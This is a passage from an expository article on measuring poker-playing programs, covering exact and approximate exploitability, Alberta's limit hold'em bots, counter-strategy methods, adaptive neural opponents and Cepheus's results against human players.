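Finally, the calculation splits into independent pieces. Seven betting sequences lead to the flop and 1,755 flops are distinct, so there are 12,285 pieces for each seat and 24,570 in all. Each piece took about 4.5 minutes, for a total of 76 days of processor time. The whole calculation took just over a day on 72 processors.

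"Ten years to a day" understates the improvement, because the ten-year figure assumes a hypothetical speed of three billion states a second, far beyond any single processor of the time. The public tree, the sorting and the merged suits together reduce the computation by a factor of about 18,000. The new method takes 76 days of processor time, so the old one would have taken some 3,800 years, or about fifty years on the same 72 processors.

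The result for a player who always raises matched a figure posted on a poker forum in 2007, and the group also checked the program on small games. In the 2011 study, the group then measured more than three dozen strategies, using ten years of processor time.

### Alberta's programs against Cepheus and against a best response

Once Cepheus existed, Bowling and colleagues could score their older programs both by exploitability and by average loss to Cepheus over a million duplicate pairs, or two million hands. Murgoci and colleagues judge how well a program exploits an opponent by dividing its winnings by what a best response would win, and the last column gives this ratio for Cepheus.

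| Program | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/g) | Cepheus's share of the maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298.1 | 27.4 ± 2.9 | 9% |
| Polaris 2007 | 275.9 | 26.2 ± 3.0 | 9% |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 ± 2.7 | 8% |
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 ± 2.6 | 9% |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 | 4% |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 ± 2.5 | 8% |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 | 8% |
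| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 | 25% |
| Cepheus 2014 | 0.986 | 0 | |

The group's 2003 program, PsOpti4, lost 74.9 ± 23.7 mbb/g to Cepheus over 40,000 hands. PsOpti4 took too long over each decision for anyone to calculate its exploitability.

Polaris 2008 won its match against professionals, yet a best response would beat it by 235 mbb/g, nearly five times what a professional hopes to win from a weaker player. In a 2016 thesis, Johanson calls Polaris "shockingly exploitable by human standards". Cepheus wins only 22 mbb/g from Polaris. With a standard deviation of 5,000 mbb per hand, a win rate of 235 mbb/g would typically become statistically significant after about 1,700 hands, while a win rate of 22 mbb/g would take about 195,000.

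The gap is so large because a perfect strategy profits from only some mistakes. If Ann calls with too weak a hand, she loses money to anyone who plays well. If she bluffs too often, she may lose nothing until somebody adjusts to it. In the one-card game, a perfect Ben calls a bet with a queen one time in three. Against him, Ann loses one unit on average with a jack whether she bluffs or passes, so bluffing with half her jacks costs her nothing extra. But a Ben who knows she bluffs this often calls with every queen and wins 1/18 of a unit more per hand, so Ann is exploitable.

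Most of the weakness of the Alberta programs was of this kind, since Cepheus won less than a tenth of what a worst-case opponent could have won from all but one of them. The exception is the CFR-BR strategy, which uses the same buckets as Hyperborean 2011 and loses about as much to Cepheus, though it is far less exploitable. Training against an unrestricted opponent probably removed the wrong frequencies that only a specialised opponent can exploit, but not the mistakes caused by putting different hands in one bucket.

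### Strategy grafting and the 2009 program

Hyperborean 2009 was much more exploitable than the 2008 program (441 against 267 mbb/g) and yet lost less to Cepheus. It was built with a technique that Waugh, Bard and Bowling (2009), in *Strategy Grafting in Extensive Games*, introduced to get finer buckets than any computer could handle at once:

1. Solve an ordinary abstraction to get a base strategy.
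2. Divide the player's decisions into groups.
3. For each group, solve a new game in which the player has much finer buckets inside the group and must follow the base strategy everywhere else. The opponent learns its whole strategy afresh each time.
4. Join the solutions, called grafts, into one strategy.

The program entered in the competition took almost six days to compute on 640 processors. It beat the 2008 entry by 18.1 mbb/g and the 2007 entry by 18.7 mbb/g, with margins of error under 2 mbb/g. It even won by 2.1 mbb/g against a strategy from the largest single abstraction the group had solved.

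Finer buckets explain the better results. Waugh and colleagues suggest that finer buckets avoid more dominated actions, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. A coarse bucket can group a hand for which calling is dominated with one for which calling is right, so the program sometimes calls with the wrong hand. Any competent opponent, including Cepheus, profits from these errors.

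The strategy is exploitable because its pieces are solved separately. A good strategy hides its cards by betting strong and weak hands in the right proportions, so the right way to play a queen depends on how the same player plays kings and jacks. In the group's tests on Leduc hold'em, each graft handled one private card. The graft for queens was computed as if the base strategy would play the kings, but in the finished program a different graft played them. The proportions can then be wrong, and an opponent who knows the strategy can infer a good deal about the cards from the bets. Bowling and colleagues call the technique "unsound". Waugh and colleagues knew of the danger and relied on the common base strategy to limit it. They also proved that grafting cannot do much worse than the base strategy against an opponent who plays the best counter to that base. But the proof requires the designer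 to know the opponent's abstraction or to leave the opponent unrestricted, and neither was possible in the full game.

Leduc hold'em showed the same split. One base strategy, which did not distinguish jacks from queens before the public card, was exploitable for 246.8 thousandths of a small bet per hand and lost 6.6 on average to the other eight strategies in a round-robin. With grafts from the start of the hand, it won 17.9 on average, but its exploitability rose to 465.9. Three of the six grafted strategies were exploitable for more than the 500 a player loses by always folding.

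Against Cepheus, the 2009 program lost 3.6 mbb/g less than the 2008 program, but the margin on that difference is about ±3.7 if the two matches were independent, so the improvement is less certain than it appears in the table. The direct match between the two programs is much stronger evidence that grafting helped in ordinary play. The rise in exploitability was calculated exactly, so it has no margin of error.

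Excluding 2009, the two scores rank the Alberta programs in almost the same order. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the programs came from the same laboratory and used much the same method, and each usually had a larger abstraction than the one before, so both scores fell together. *DeepStack* (2017), the paper on the no-limit program of that name, describes the relationship between match results and exploitability in limit hold'em as "indiscernible". The Alberta programs show a clearer relationship than that, but it is less clear among programs from different designers, such as the entrants in the 2010 competition.

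### How good a standard exploitability is

A strategy that is exploitable for 37 mbb/g cannot lose more than that on average over both seats, even to opponents that nobody has built yet. A good record against existing programs does not limit how much the strategy could lose to others. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that testing against fixed opponents can reward brittle programs, which profit from those opponents' particular flaws but are easy to beat themselves. It therefore uses exact exploitability to check the programs it generates.

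Exploitability also has no sampling error. Hyperborean 2010 and 2011 lost 10.8 and 8.0 mbb/g to Cepheus, but even after two million hands each, the error margins are too wide to say which did better. Their exploitability was 135.4 and 106.0 mbb/g, correct to the limits of computer arithmetic. This precision let the Alberta group detect overfitting to an abstraction, which would have been very hard to see in match results.

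Measuring exploitability can also overturn beliefs about which learning methods work. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) released exact exploitability calculations for five large games and used them to compare learning methods over more than 7,000 training runs. Researchers had built methods based on fictitious play or CFR because they thought ordinary self-play learning failed in games with hidden information, but these methods did no better than generic policy gradient methods such as PPO. The question remains open, since *BluffJAX* had found that PPO oscillated on Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, but both sides can use exploitability to compare their results.

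The main objection is that the worst-case opponent has unrealistically complete knowledge of the strategy. Johanson and colleagues themselves thought it unlikely that an opponent without this knowledge could win the full amount, even from the least exploitable program they had measured.

An experiment in Johanson's thesis suggests how hard it is to learn an opponent's weaknesses. Between 2007 and 2009, the Alberta group let visitors to a play-money website play against Polaris. In 2009, the group used the million hands recorded by then to build a counter-strategy, treating all the visitors as one opponent. It won 341 ± 59 mbb/g over 35,839 hands, while the versions of Polaris had won between 120 and 155 mbb/g. This was not a controlled comparison, since the players who chose to face the counter-strategy may have been different. Still, the group needed a million hands and a large computation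 to exploit amateurs, whose mistakes are probably easier to find than a program's. A professional with only a few thousand hands against Polaris had a much harder task.

This objection is weaker for a program that stays available for years, or whose strategy is public. Anyone can look up how Cepheus plays, and an opponent with a computer could prepare against it, so exploitability comes close to measuring the real risk. For a single match of a few thousand hands against a person, it greatly exaggerates the danger.

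Exploitability also doesn't measure how much a strategy wins against other opponents. A player who folds every hand is less exploitable than one who always calls, yet loses to almost everyone. A strategy with low exploitability may win very little from weak opponents.

The calculation requires a fixed strategy that the tester can consult at every information set. Polaris 2008 did not have one, because it switched among five strategies as it played. The 235.3 in the table is the exploitability of one of these, which the group called Pink. Competitors' programs could be measured only with help from the people who wrote them.

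Exploitability can't be computed for people, because nobody can write down what they would do in every situation. Their loss to Cepheus is the best substitute. Bowling and colleagues took 821 visitors to the Cepheus website who had played at least 500 hands, ranked them on one half of their hands and scored them on the other half, so that luck in the ranking hands would not affect the scores. From the weakest fifth to the strongest, the groups lost 225, 195, 119, 106 and 87 mbb/g. Even the strongest fifth lost more than any of Alberta's programs in the table.

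Large neural networks are harder to measure this way than stored tables. After merging suits, limit hold'em has 1.38 × 10^13 information sets. A program with a stored table looks up the answer for each, but a network has to compute it. At a million answers a second, that would take 160 days. Many processors could share the work, so a small network can be measured exactly, though it takes a lot of computation. Networks that read raw cards may play two hands that differ only in suit names slightly differently, which makes merging suits invalid. The tester then has to either rename the suits in a standard way before each query, which strictly speaking tests a slightly different player, or do about 23 times as much work.

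### Local best response

When an exact answer costs too much, a tester can use local best response (LBR), the source of the minimum figures for Deep CFR and Neural ReCFR-B in the full game. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced the method. LBR plays ordinary hands against the program and can consult the program's strategy as it goes:

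1. At the start, treat every hand the opponent could hold as equally likely.
2. After each of the opponent's actions, multiply the probability of each hand by how often the strategy takes that action with it, and rescale so that the total is one. Hands that would rarely have acted this way become unlikely.
3. When it is LBR's turn, work out its chance of winning a showdown against those hands, over all the public cards still to come.
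4. Estimate the value of calling and of each bet, assuming that both players will only check and call from then on.
5. Take the action with the highest value, or fold if every value is below zero.

For a bet, the estimate is

value = f × P + (1 − f) × [ w × (P + b) − (1 − w) × (c + b) ]

P is the pot, c is the cost of calling, b is the size of any bet beyond the call, f is the probability that the opponent folds, and w is the chance of winning against the hands that don't fold. In the river model, the pot is 120 and Ann may bet 20. If she has a losing hand and Ben folds half the time, betting is worth 1/2 × 120 − 1/2 × 20 = 50 units and checking is worth nothing, so LBR bluffs. If Ben folded one time in seven, as he should, the bluff would be worth 120/7 − 120/7 = 0. LBR finds the true best response here because no betting can follow. Earlier in a hand, LBR makes mistakes because its assumption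 that nobody will bet again is false.

Because of those mistakes, LBR's average winnings are only a lower bound on the true exploitability. LBR cannot win more on average than the best legal strategy, but it may win much less. A test only estimates LBR's average winnings, with a margin of error from the luck of the cards.

Lisý and Bowling used LBR on no-limit hold'em, where nobody can calculate exact exploitability. The four competition programs they tested were each exploitable for more than 3,180 mbb per hand, over four times what a player would lose by always folding. In the 2016 competition, the margin in every match among the three best entrants was less than 24 mbb per hand. The gap between match results and exploitability was thus more than a hundredfold, compared with roughly tenfold for most of Alberta's limit hold'em programs.

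LBR's result depends heavily on its settings. Against Hyperborean's 2013 no-limit program, LBR with 56 bet sizes won 619 mbb per hand when it could bet from the start, and 5,062 when it had to check and call until the turn. Betting early makes opponents fold hands on which they would have lost more later. LBR also wins less by betting early against a player who always calls. With 200 big blinds each, it bets everything as soon as it is ahead and wins 34 big blinds a hand, or 49 if it has to wait until the turn. A best response waits for all five public cards, bets everything with the better half of its hands, and wins about 50.

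In one test the bound was useless. Lisý and Bowling built a program that did not group cards but used only two bet sizes. With the same two sizes, a full best response won 90 mbb per hand from it, while LBR lost 536. When LBR could choose from 56 sizes, it won 2,403, because the program had no good responses to sizes other than its original two. A low or negative LBR score can therefore mean either that the strategy is strong or that LBR missed its weaknesses. DeepStack beat LBR by more than 350 mbb per hand, which is encouraging, particularly since the older programs lost heavily to LBR, but DeepStack's exploitability remains unknown.

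The method was still in use in 2026, when *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* applied it to a no-limit program with almost the same settings, including the rule that LBR only checks and calls in the first two rounds.

### Training an opponent to find the weaknesses

LBR relies on facts about poker, such as the chance of winning a showdown, so it does not carry over easily to other games. Finbarr Timbers and colleagues proposed a more general method in 2020 and published it as *Approximate Exploitability* (2022). They keep the program under test fixed and train a second program only to beat it. This exploiter combines deep reinforcement learning with a search that uses knowledge of the fixed program's strategy. Its average winnings after training are the estimate of the fixed program's exploitability. The group tested the method on several two-player games, against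 opponents that included programs in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess and Go program.

The learner's problem is easier than ordinary self-play. Its opponent never changes, so it avoids the kind of cycling that kept DQN from converging. It also does not need to randomize its actions, because against a fixed strategy some deterministic strategy always does at least as well as any other.

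This too gives a lower bound because, as with LBR, the exploiter is one legal strategy among many. If training stops too early or the network is too small, the exploiter will miss weaknesses and can make a poor strategy look safe. The estimate usually rises with the effort spent on the exploiter, so two programs can be compared fairly only if their exploiters had the same training. The estimate is also slow to compute. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, approximate exploitability took up to 12 hours to compute for a single strategy in games much smaller than hold'em, and up to 24 hours for the largest networks tested.

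Every opponent that beats a program gives a lower bound on its exploitability, so testers can run several and keep the highest figure, as long as they confirm it on fresh hands. Cepheus is one candidate, but the Alberta table shows how weak its bound can be. Limit hold'em is a good game for measuring how much LBR and trained exploiters miss, because their results can be compared with the exact exploitability.

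## Strength against a varied field of opponents

A strategy's match results depend on its opponents, but its exploitability does not. A program that nobody can beat by much may still finish behind a more exploitable one that wins more money from beginners. Results can also be circular, with program A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, so that no ranking agrees with all of them.

### Three players who beat each other in a circle

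The river model, in which each player has put in 60 units and one of them may bet 20 more, is enough to produce a circle. Suppose three players take turns in both seats and always bet their winning hands. They differ in how they bluff and fold:

- A bluffs with 30% of losing hands and never folds.
- B never bluffs and folds to half of all bets.
- C never bluffs and never folds.

If the bettor bluffs with a fraction b of losing hands and the other player folds to a fraction f of bets, the bettor wins 10 − 10b − 10f + 70bf units on average. This is 12.5 units when A bets against B and 10 when B bets against A. A therefore gains 2.5 units over two hands, or 1.25 units (125 mbb) per hand. The table gives all results in mbb/g from the row player's point of view.

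| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total | Exploitability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | | +125 | −150 | −25 | 150 |
| B | −125 | | +250 | +125 | 1,500 |
| C | +150 | −250 | | −100 | 500 |

A beats B because B folds too often and lets A's bluffs succeed. B beats C because C bets only winning hands, so every fold saves B 20 units. C beats A because C calls all of A's bluffs, and A bluffs about twice as often as an equilibrium player would.

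A rating system such as Elo gives each player one number and predicts that the player with the higher number will win, so no set of ratings can predict all three of these results. The totals also depend on who enters. If a second copy of A joins, B's total falls to 0 and C's rises to +50, which moves C from last place to first even though its play hasn't changed.

### Two ways to choose a winner

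The Annual Computer Poker Competition used two scoring rules. The total bankroll event added up each program's winnings against all the others. The instant runoff event removed the program with the lowest total, recalculated the totals from the matches among the remaining programs, and repeated this until one was left.

B wins the three-player contest on total winnings, with +125. Under the runoff rule, C goes out first with −100, and A then beats B. Adding a copy of A does not change the runoff winner, because one of the two copies goes out first and the contest continues as before.

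Ranking by total winnings favors players who take as much as possible from weak opponents. B ranks first because it wins 250 mbb/g from C, although B is by far the easiest of the three to exploit. The runoff removes C, so B's profit from C no longer counts.

### The 2010 competition

Real programs showed a similar pattern. Johanson and colleagues calculated the exploitability of seven programs from the 2010 competition with help from the programs' developers, and Johanson later published more of the programs' match results. The match columns show each program's winnings against Rockhopper, the top-ranked program that year, and PULPO, the winner of the bankroll event. All figures are in mbb/g.

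| Program | Against Rockhopper | Against PULPO | Exploitability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperborean (runoff version) | −3 ± 2 | +2 ± 4 | 135 |
| Hyperborean (bankroll version) | −1 ± 4 | +9 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | +1 ± 5 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | | +7 ± 5 | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 ± 6 | −32 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | −125 ± 5 | 422 |

The first four programs were nearly level with one another, with at most 7 mbb/g between Rockhopper and any of the other three. The match results do not show that a best response would win more than twice as much from Rockhopper as from either version of Hyperborean.

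PULPO did not beat any of those four. It won the bankroll event, despite having the second-highest exploitability in the table, because it won more from the weakest program, Littlerock, which lost 125 mbb/g to PULPO and 77 to Rockhopper. PULPO's results against the other six programs add up to about 138, and Rockhopper's to about 134, although Rockhopper beat all six. Those totals are too close to separate, since each has a margin of error of about 12, and the real event also included other programs.

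PULPO's designers did not aim for an equilibrium. The program never randomised, which Johanson and colleagues describe as giving up safety for better results against weak opponents. Earlier winners had also depended on weak opponents. A 2009 paper in Johanson's thesis reports that the bankroll winners of the two most recent competitions at the time had lost to some opponents but made up for it with large wins over the weakest.

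The two rules sometimes pick the same winner. Slumbot won both the runoff and the bankroll events in the 2012 competition. When Johanson repeated the exploitability measurements for that competition, Slumbot's 90.9 mbb/g was the lowest of the four programs measured.

### Why near-perfect play wins little from weak players

Suppose an equilibrium player joins A, B and C. It bluffs with one losing hand in seven, folds to one bet in seven, and breaks even against all three. Its total winnings of 0 place it behind B, although a best response could win 1,500 mbb/g from B.

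The equilibrium player profits only from mistakes that lose money against its own strategy. An opponent who folds too often loses nothing by it, because the equilibrium player bluffs at a rate that makes calling and folding equally good.

Most games offer more chances to make mistakes of that kind, so an equilibrium player does win something from weak opponents. Murgoci and colleagues measured how much in Leduc hold'em, the six-card game, using simple programs with fixed habits. The figures are in chips per hand, where each player antes one chip. (The paper labels the best-response figures as big blinds, but a player who nearly always folds cannot lose much more than the ante, so the unit must be the same.)

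| Opponent | Equilibrium wins | Best response wins | Equilibrium's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Folds almost every time | 0.58 | 1.09 | 53% |
| Always calls | 0.64 | 1.47 | 44% |
| Chooses at random | 0.66 | 2.38 | 28% |
| Raises 95% of the time | 0.37 | 2.37 | 15% |
| "Nit", which plays only good hands | 0.03 | 0.60 | 5% |

The nit folds every jack it can before the public card appears, then folds nearly everything except pairs and kings. A best response bluffs it constantly, but the equilibrium strategy bluffs at its usual rate and wins almost nothing from it.

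### Trading safety for profit

A counter-strategy is a strategy built to beat a particular opponent. A best response is the most profitable counter-strategy, but it can lose heavily to anyone else. Against B, the best response is to bluff with every losing hand and fold to every bet. This strategy wins 1,500 mbb/g from B, but its exploitability is 3,000 mbb/g.

The simplest compromise is to toss a biased coin before each hand and play either the best response or the equilibrium. Profit and risk then rise in proportion. A player who uses the best response one hand in seven wins 214 mbb/g from B and is exploitable for 429 mbb/g.

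Restricted Nash response, another Alberta method, gets more profit for the same risk. It starts from a model of the opponent and solves an altered game, in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and may play freely otherwise. When p is 0, the solution is an ordinary equilibrium, and when p is 1, it is a best response to the model. Applied to B, it gives three different strategies:

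| Value of p | Counter-strategy | Wins from B (mbb/g) | Exploitability (mbb/g) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 2/7 | Equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/7 and 6/7 | Bluff every losing hand, fold to one bet in seven | 1,071 | 429 |
| Above 6/7 | Bluff every losing hand, fold to every bet | 1,500 | 3,000 |

The changes come when the free part of the opponent's play can no longer offset the model's tendencies. B folds to half of all bets. If p is 0.2, the forced folds cover only 10% of bets, and the opponent can fold enough in its free play to reach the correct rate of one in seven. Once p passes 2/7, the forced folds alone exceed one in seven, and bluffing every time is profitable whatever the opponent does in the rest of its play.

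B's other habit, never bluffing, is riskier to exploit. Folding to every bet gains a further 429 mbb/g from B but adds 2,571 to the exploitability, because a different opponent could bluff every time. The middle strategy therefore exploits only the less risky habit. It wins five times as much from B as the coin toss does, with the same exploitability of 429.

Plotting winnings from the opponent against exploitability for each value of p gives the trade-off curve. A hold'em opponent has many weaknesses, so the curve has many small steps instead of the two here. It rises steeply and then flattens, because the last part of the profit adds most of the risk. If the opponent model is exact, no strategy with the same exploitability can win more from that opponent.

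The method originally went through the whole altered game in every iteration. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot, 2011) combined it with a form of CFR that samples only parts of the game. The sampled version learned faster in smaller games. In two-player limit hold'em, it quickly found strategies that won more from their opponents than an equilibrium strategy did.

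### Models built from observed hands

In practice, an opponent's strategy is unknown, so a program has to model it from observed play. The simplest model estimates the probability of each action at an information set as the fraction of the time the opponent took that action there. Limit hold'em has so many information sets that even a long record of play has no observations for most of them, and the Alberta group filled these gaps by assuming that the opponent would call.

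Johanson and Michael Bowling tested restricted Nash response with such models in 2009. The target was a strategy similar to Orange, an aggressive strategy from the 2007 match against professionals. They found three problems:

- As p rose, the counter-strategies won more from the model but eventually did worse against the actual strategy.
- With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising p made the counter-strategies more exploitable and also less profitable.
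- The observations had to come from games against Probe, a program that never folds and so sees how the opponent plays in every kind of situation. A million hands of the target playing itself were useless.

Their solution, data biased response, replaces the single p with a separate confidence P(I) for each information set I. The altered game then requires the opponent to play

σ(I, a) = P(I) × model(I, a) + (1 − P(I)) × free(I, a)

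where the free part is whatever the opponent chooses. The confidence depends on how often the opponent has acted at that information set. One rule raises it in equal steps up to ten observations. With a maximum of 90%, an information set seen three times gets a confidence of 27%, and one seen ten times or more gets 90%. One that nobody has seen gets zero, so the method prepares for the worst there and no longer assumes a call.

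This rule avoided all three problems. As few as 100 observed hands did little harm, but also brought little profit. Hands from self-play became useful, though less so than hands against Probe. Setting the confidence to its maximum after one observation still overfitted the model, but waiting for ten observations before doing so did not.

In this test, the imitation of Orange was exploitable for only 28 mbb/g within the group's five-bucket abstraction, so no counter-strategy in that abstraction could win more against it. All the exploitability figures were measured within the same abstraction, and the counter-strategies were probably much more exploitable in the full game.

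The method did far better against people. The counter-strategy that won 341 mbb/g from visitors to a play-money website was a data biased response. It grouped cards into only eight buckets per round. Polaris 2008 used a much finer abstraction but won only 120 mbb/g on the same site. The two programs may have faced different visitors, but finer card groups evidently mattered less against amateurs than information about their habits.

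### Polaris and its component strategies

Building a counter-strategy takes too long to do during a match, so Polaris relied on several strategies computed in advance. In 2007 the Alberta group told Laak and Eslami the code name of the strategy at the start of each match, so that they would know if they met it again. The program's only win that year came from an aggressive strategy trained with a bonus for the winner. The two professionals found this strategy much harder to play against than the equilibrium strategy, even though the equilibrium strategy used a card abstraction four times as large.

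For the 2008 event, Polaris chose among five strategies during play. One, called Pink, was the equilibrium of an abstraction. The other four came from games with altered payoffs:

| Strategy | Change to the payoffs in training | Exploitability (mbb/g) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pink | None | 235.3 |
| Orange | 7% more for every win | 227.5 |
| Peach | 7% more when the opponent folds | 228.3 |
| Red | 7% less lost at a showdown | 257.2 |
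| Green | 7% less lost at a showdown, 7% less won when the opponent folds | 263.7 |

Polaris could play only one of its five strategies in each hand, but to choose well it needed to know how all five would have done against the current opponent. It estimated this after every hand by importance sampling. The estimates were biased, but the risk was limited, because even an opponent who always knew which strategy Polaris was using could win only about 264 mbb/g against the weakest one.

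The four altered strategies were general styles, not aimed at any particular player. Nolan Bard and colleagues at Alberta later combined the same selection method with data biased response, an approach they call implicit modelling. The designers anticipate the kinds of opponents the program may meet, group them into types and compute a counter-strategy for each type. During a match, the program estimates how well each counter-strategy would do and switches to the best one.

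### Networks that adapt during a match

Two papers from the spring of 2026 trained transformers to adapt without a fixed list of counter-strategies. *StratFormer*, from April, tested only on Leduc hold'em, and *AlphaExploitem*, from May, tested on Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em. Neither tested on Texas hold'em.

AlphaExploitem, which reads the record of earlier hands, trains against three kinds of opponent: strong past versions of itself, a wider range of past versions, and simple programs with fixed flaws. Murgoci and colleagues tested it against those simple programs and others it had not played in training.

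| Opponents | Equilibrium | AlphaExploitem without earlier hands | AlphaExploitem with earlier hands | Best response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leduc, met in training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |
| Kuhn, met in training | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

In Leduc, measured in average chips per hand, the program won 72% of the possible amount from opponents it had trained against and 60% from new ones, while the equilibrium strategy won less than 30% from either group. The result against new opponents is good evidence that the program learned to recognise general habits rather than just memorising its training opponents.

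StratFormer learns in two stages. In the first, the program plays an equilibrium strategy and learns to predict the opponent's actions. Its input includes running totals of how often the opponent has folded, called and raised in five kinds of situation. In the second, it learns to move towards the best response. Training pulls it back towards the equilibrium with a weight that depends on the opponent's exploitability ε, in big blinds per hand:

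λ = 0.35 × max(0, 1 − ε / 0.40)

35% of the training signal rewards equilibrium play when the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy, but the whole signal rewards the best response when the opponent is exploitable for 0.4 big blinds or more.

*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) tested the program against 12 new opponents, made by distorting an equilibrium strategy in various directions. On average, the program won 0.106 big blinds a hand more than an equilibrium strategy did with the same cards. About two thirds of that gain came from one very aggressive opponent, against which the gain was 0.821. The average gain against the other 11 was 0.041.

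Caen and colleagues say that six of StratFormer's 12 gains are statistically significant, but their table shows seven, along with two significant losses. Their confidence intervals are also too narrow, because they use the large-sample multiplier of 1.96 with only three trials per opponent. The correct multiplier, 4.3, leaves five significant gains and one significant loss. That loss, of 0.171, came against an opponent that called too much, probably because StratFormer kept bluffing a player who rarely folded.

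Both papers test safety with matches against an equilibrium strategy. AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even, and StratFormer lost 0.05 big blinds a hand more than an equilibrium player did. This is weak evidence of safety, because players A, B and C also break even against an equilibrium player, and B is exploitable for 1,500 mbb/g. Neither paper reports the exploitability of its adaptive program.

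Adapting also creates a new risk, because an opponent could play one way until the program has adjusted, then switch to a strategy that beats the adjustment. All the test opponents kept the same habits throughout, except for a Kuhn program that switched every 50 hands between constant raising and constant folding. Both papers leave opponents who deliberately change their play for future work.

### A language model trained with poker rewards

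*ECHO-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) reports what looks like a clear case of training that helped against one opponent and hurt against others. The paper is mainly about making reinforcement learning cheaper by spreading the work over many rented computers, with poker as an extra demonstration. The game was no-limit Texas hold'em, and a code sample in the paper refers to six-player tables, so the result is only weak evidence about two-player limit hold'em.

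The group trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, to increase its winnings over a whole match. The table shows the average change in chips for that model and for two much larger models that had no poker training.

| Model | Rule-based 1 | Rule-based 2 | Rule-based 3 | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | +0.571 | +0.514 | +0.592 | −1.677 |
| Qwen3-0.6B after training | −0.195 | −0.599 | −0.451 | +1.245 |
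| GPT-5 | −0.216 | −0.196 | +0.146 | +0.266 |
| Grok-4 | −0.392 | −0.292 | −0.228 | +0.911 |

Song and colleagues describe the columns as four opponents. If so, training turned a loss against another language model into a profit, but turned profits against three rule-based programs into losses. The researchers suggest training against several opponents to remedy this.

The results in the original table fit a single four-player game better than separate matches against four opponents. In all nine rows, the four results add up to exactly zero before rounding. That would happen in a single game, because one player's winnings are the others' losses, but not in separate matches. The last column would then be the tested model's own result, and the first three would be the rule-based programs' results against it.

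That reading also makes the scores more plausible. Under the paper's description, an untrained 0.6-billion-weight model beats all three rule-based programs and does better against them than GPT-5. Under the alternative reading, the small model loses heavily before training, the larger models all make money, and training turns the small model's loss into the largest profit in the table. If the alternative is correct, the experiment does not show a trade-off between opponents. The paper does not report the number of hands or margins of error for these scores, so even the order of the models is uncertain.

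### The public against Cepheus

Visitors to the Cepheus website were a more varied field than any set of test programs. Bowling and colleagues report that visitors used 39,564 usernames and started 98,040 matches of 100 hands each, but finished only 20,374, about one in five. Over all the hands played, Cepheus won an average of 169.9 mbb/g.

That figure describes mostly casual play, since four usernames in five never finished a match. Polaris, which was more than 200 times as exploitable as Cepheus, had won 120 to 155 mbb/g from visitors to the play-money site. Near-perfect play therefore did not dramatically increase winnings against the public, though the two sites may have attracted different players.

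Players who quit make it harder to judge individuals. Suppose someone as good as the program wins or loses one big blind on each hand with equal probability, stops after losing the first hand, and plays a second hand after winning it. Half the time the player loses the only hand, a win rate of −1 big blind a hand. A quarter of the time the player wins both hands, a rate of +1, and a quarter of the time the player wins one and loses one, a rate of 0. The average win rate is therefore −0.25 big blinds a hand, although the player is as good as the program.

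Suppose each player is equally likely to win or lose one unit on any hand, and those who lose the first hand quit while the rest play a second. The average result over all hands is zero, but players who played both hands average +0.5 per hand, because the unlucky ones have already left. Bowling and colleagues had to make a similar selection, since a few dozen hands give almost no information about a player's skill. They kept the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands, which were only 2% of the names but had played 1,765,656 hands, about half the total.

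Ranking those players by their results would also have been misleading, because they averaged only about 2,150 hands each. In a sample half that size, luck alone gives a player's win rate a standard error of about 150 mbb/g, which is more than the gap between the best and worst groups in the final results. Even if all the players had been equally skilled, the top fifth would have seemed about 210 mbb/g better than average. The 821 players lost roughly 146 mbb/g on average, so the luckiest fifth might have appeared to beat a nearly perfect strategy.

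The group therefore ranked the players on half of their hands and scored them on the other half. Of every four consecutive hands, one from each seat went into the ranking set and one from each seat into the test set. Losses in the test set, from the weakest fifth of players to the strongest, were 225, 195, 119, 106 and 87 mbb/g.

Luck in the ranking set could still put a player in the wrong tier, but it could not improve that player's score in the test set. Misplaced players shrink the measured differences between tiers, so the real difference between the strongest and weakest fifths is probably larger than 138 mbb/g. Each tier had roughly 175,000 test hands, which gives a margin of about ±23 mbb/g. The drop from 195 to 119 is therefore clear, but the top three tiers are hard to distinguish.

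The split does not remove the effect of quitting. If a player stayed for 500 hands because of a lucky start, that luck appears in both sets, because both include hands from every block. The strongest fifth may therefore have a true loss somewhat greater than 87 mbb/g, which is already more than the 50 mbb/g that a professional hopes to win from a weaker player.
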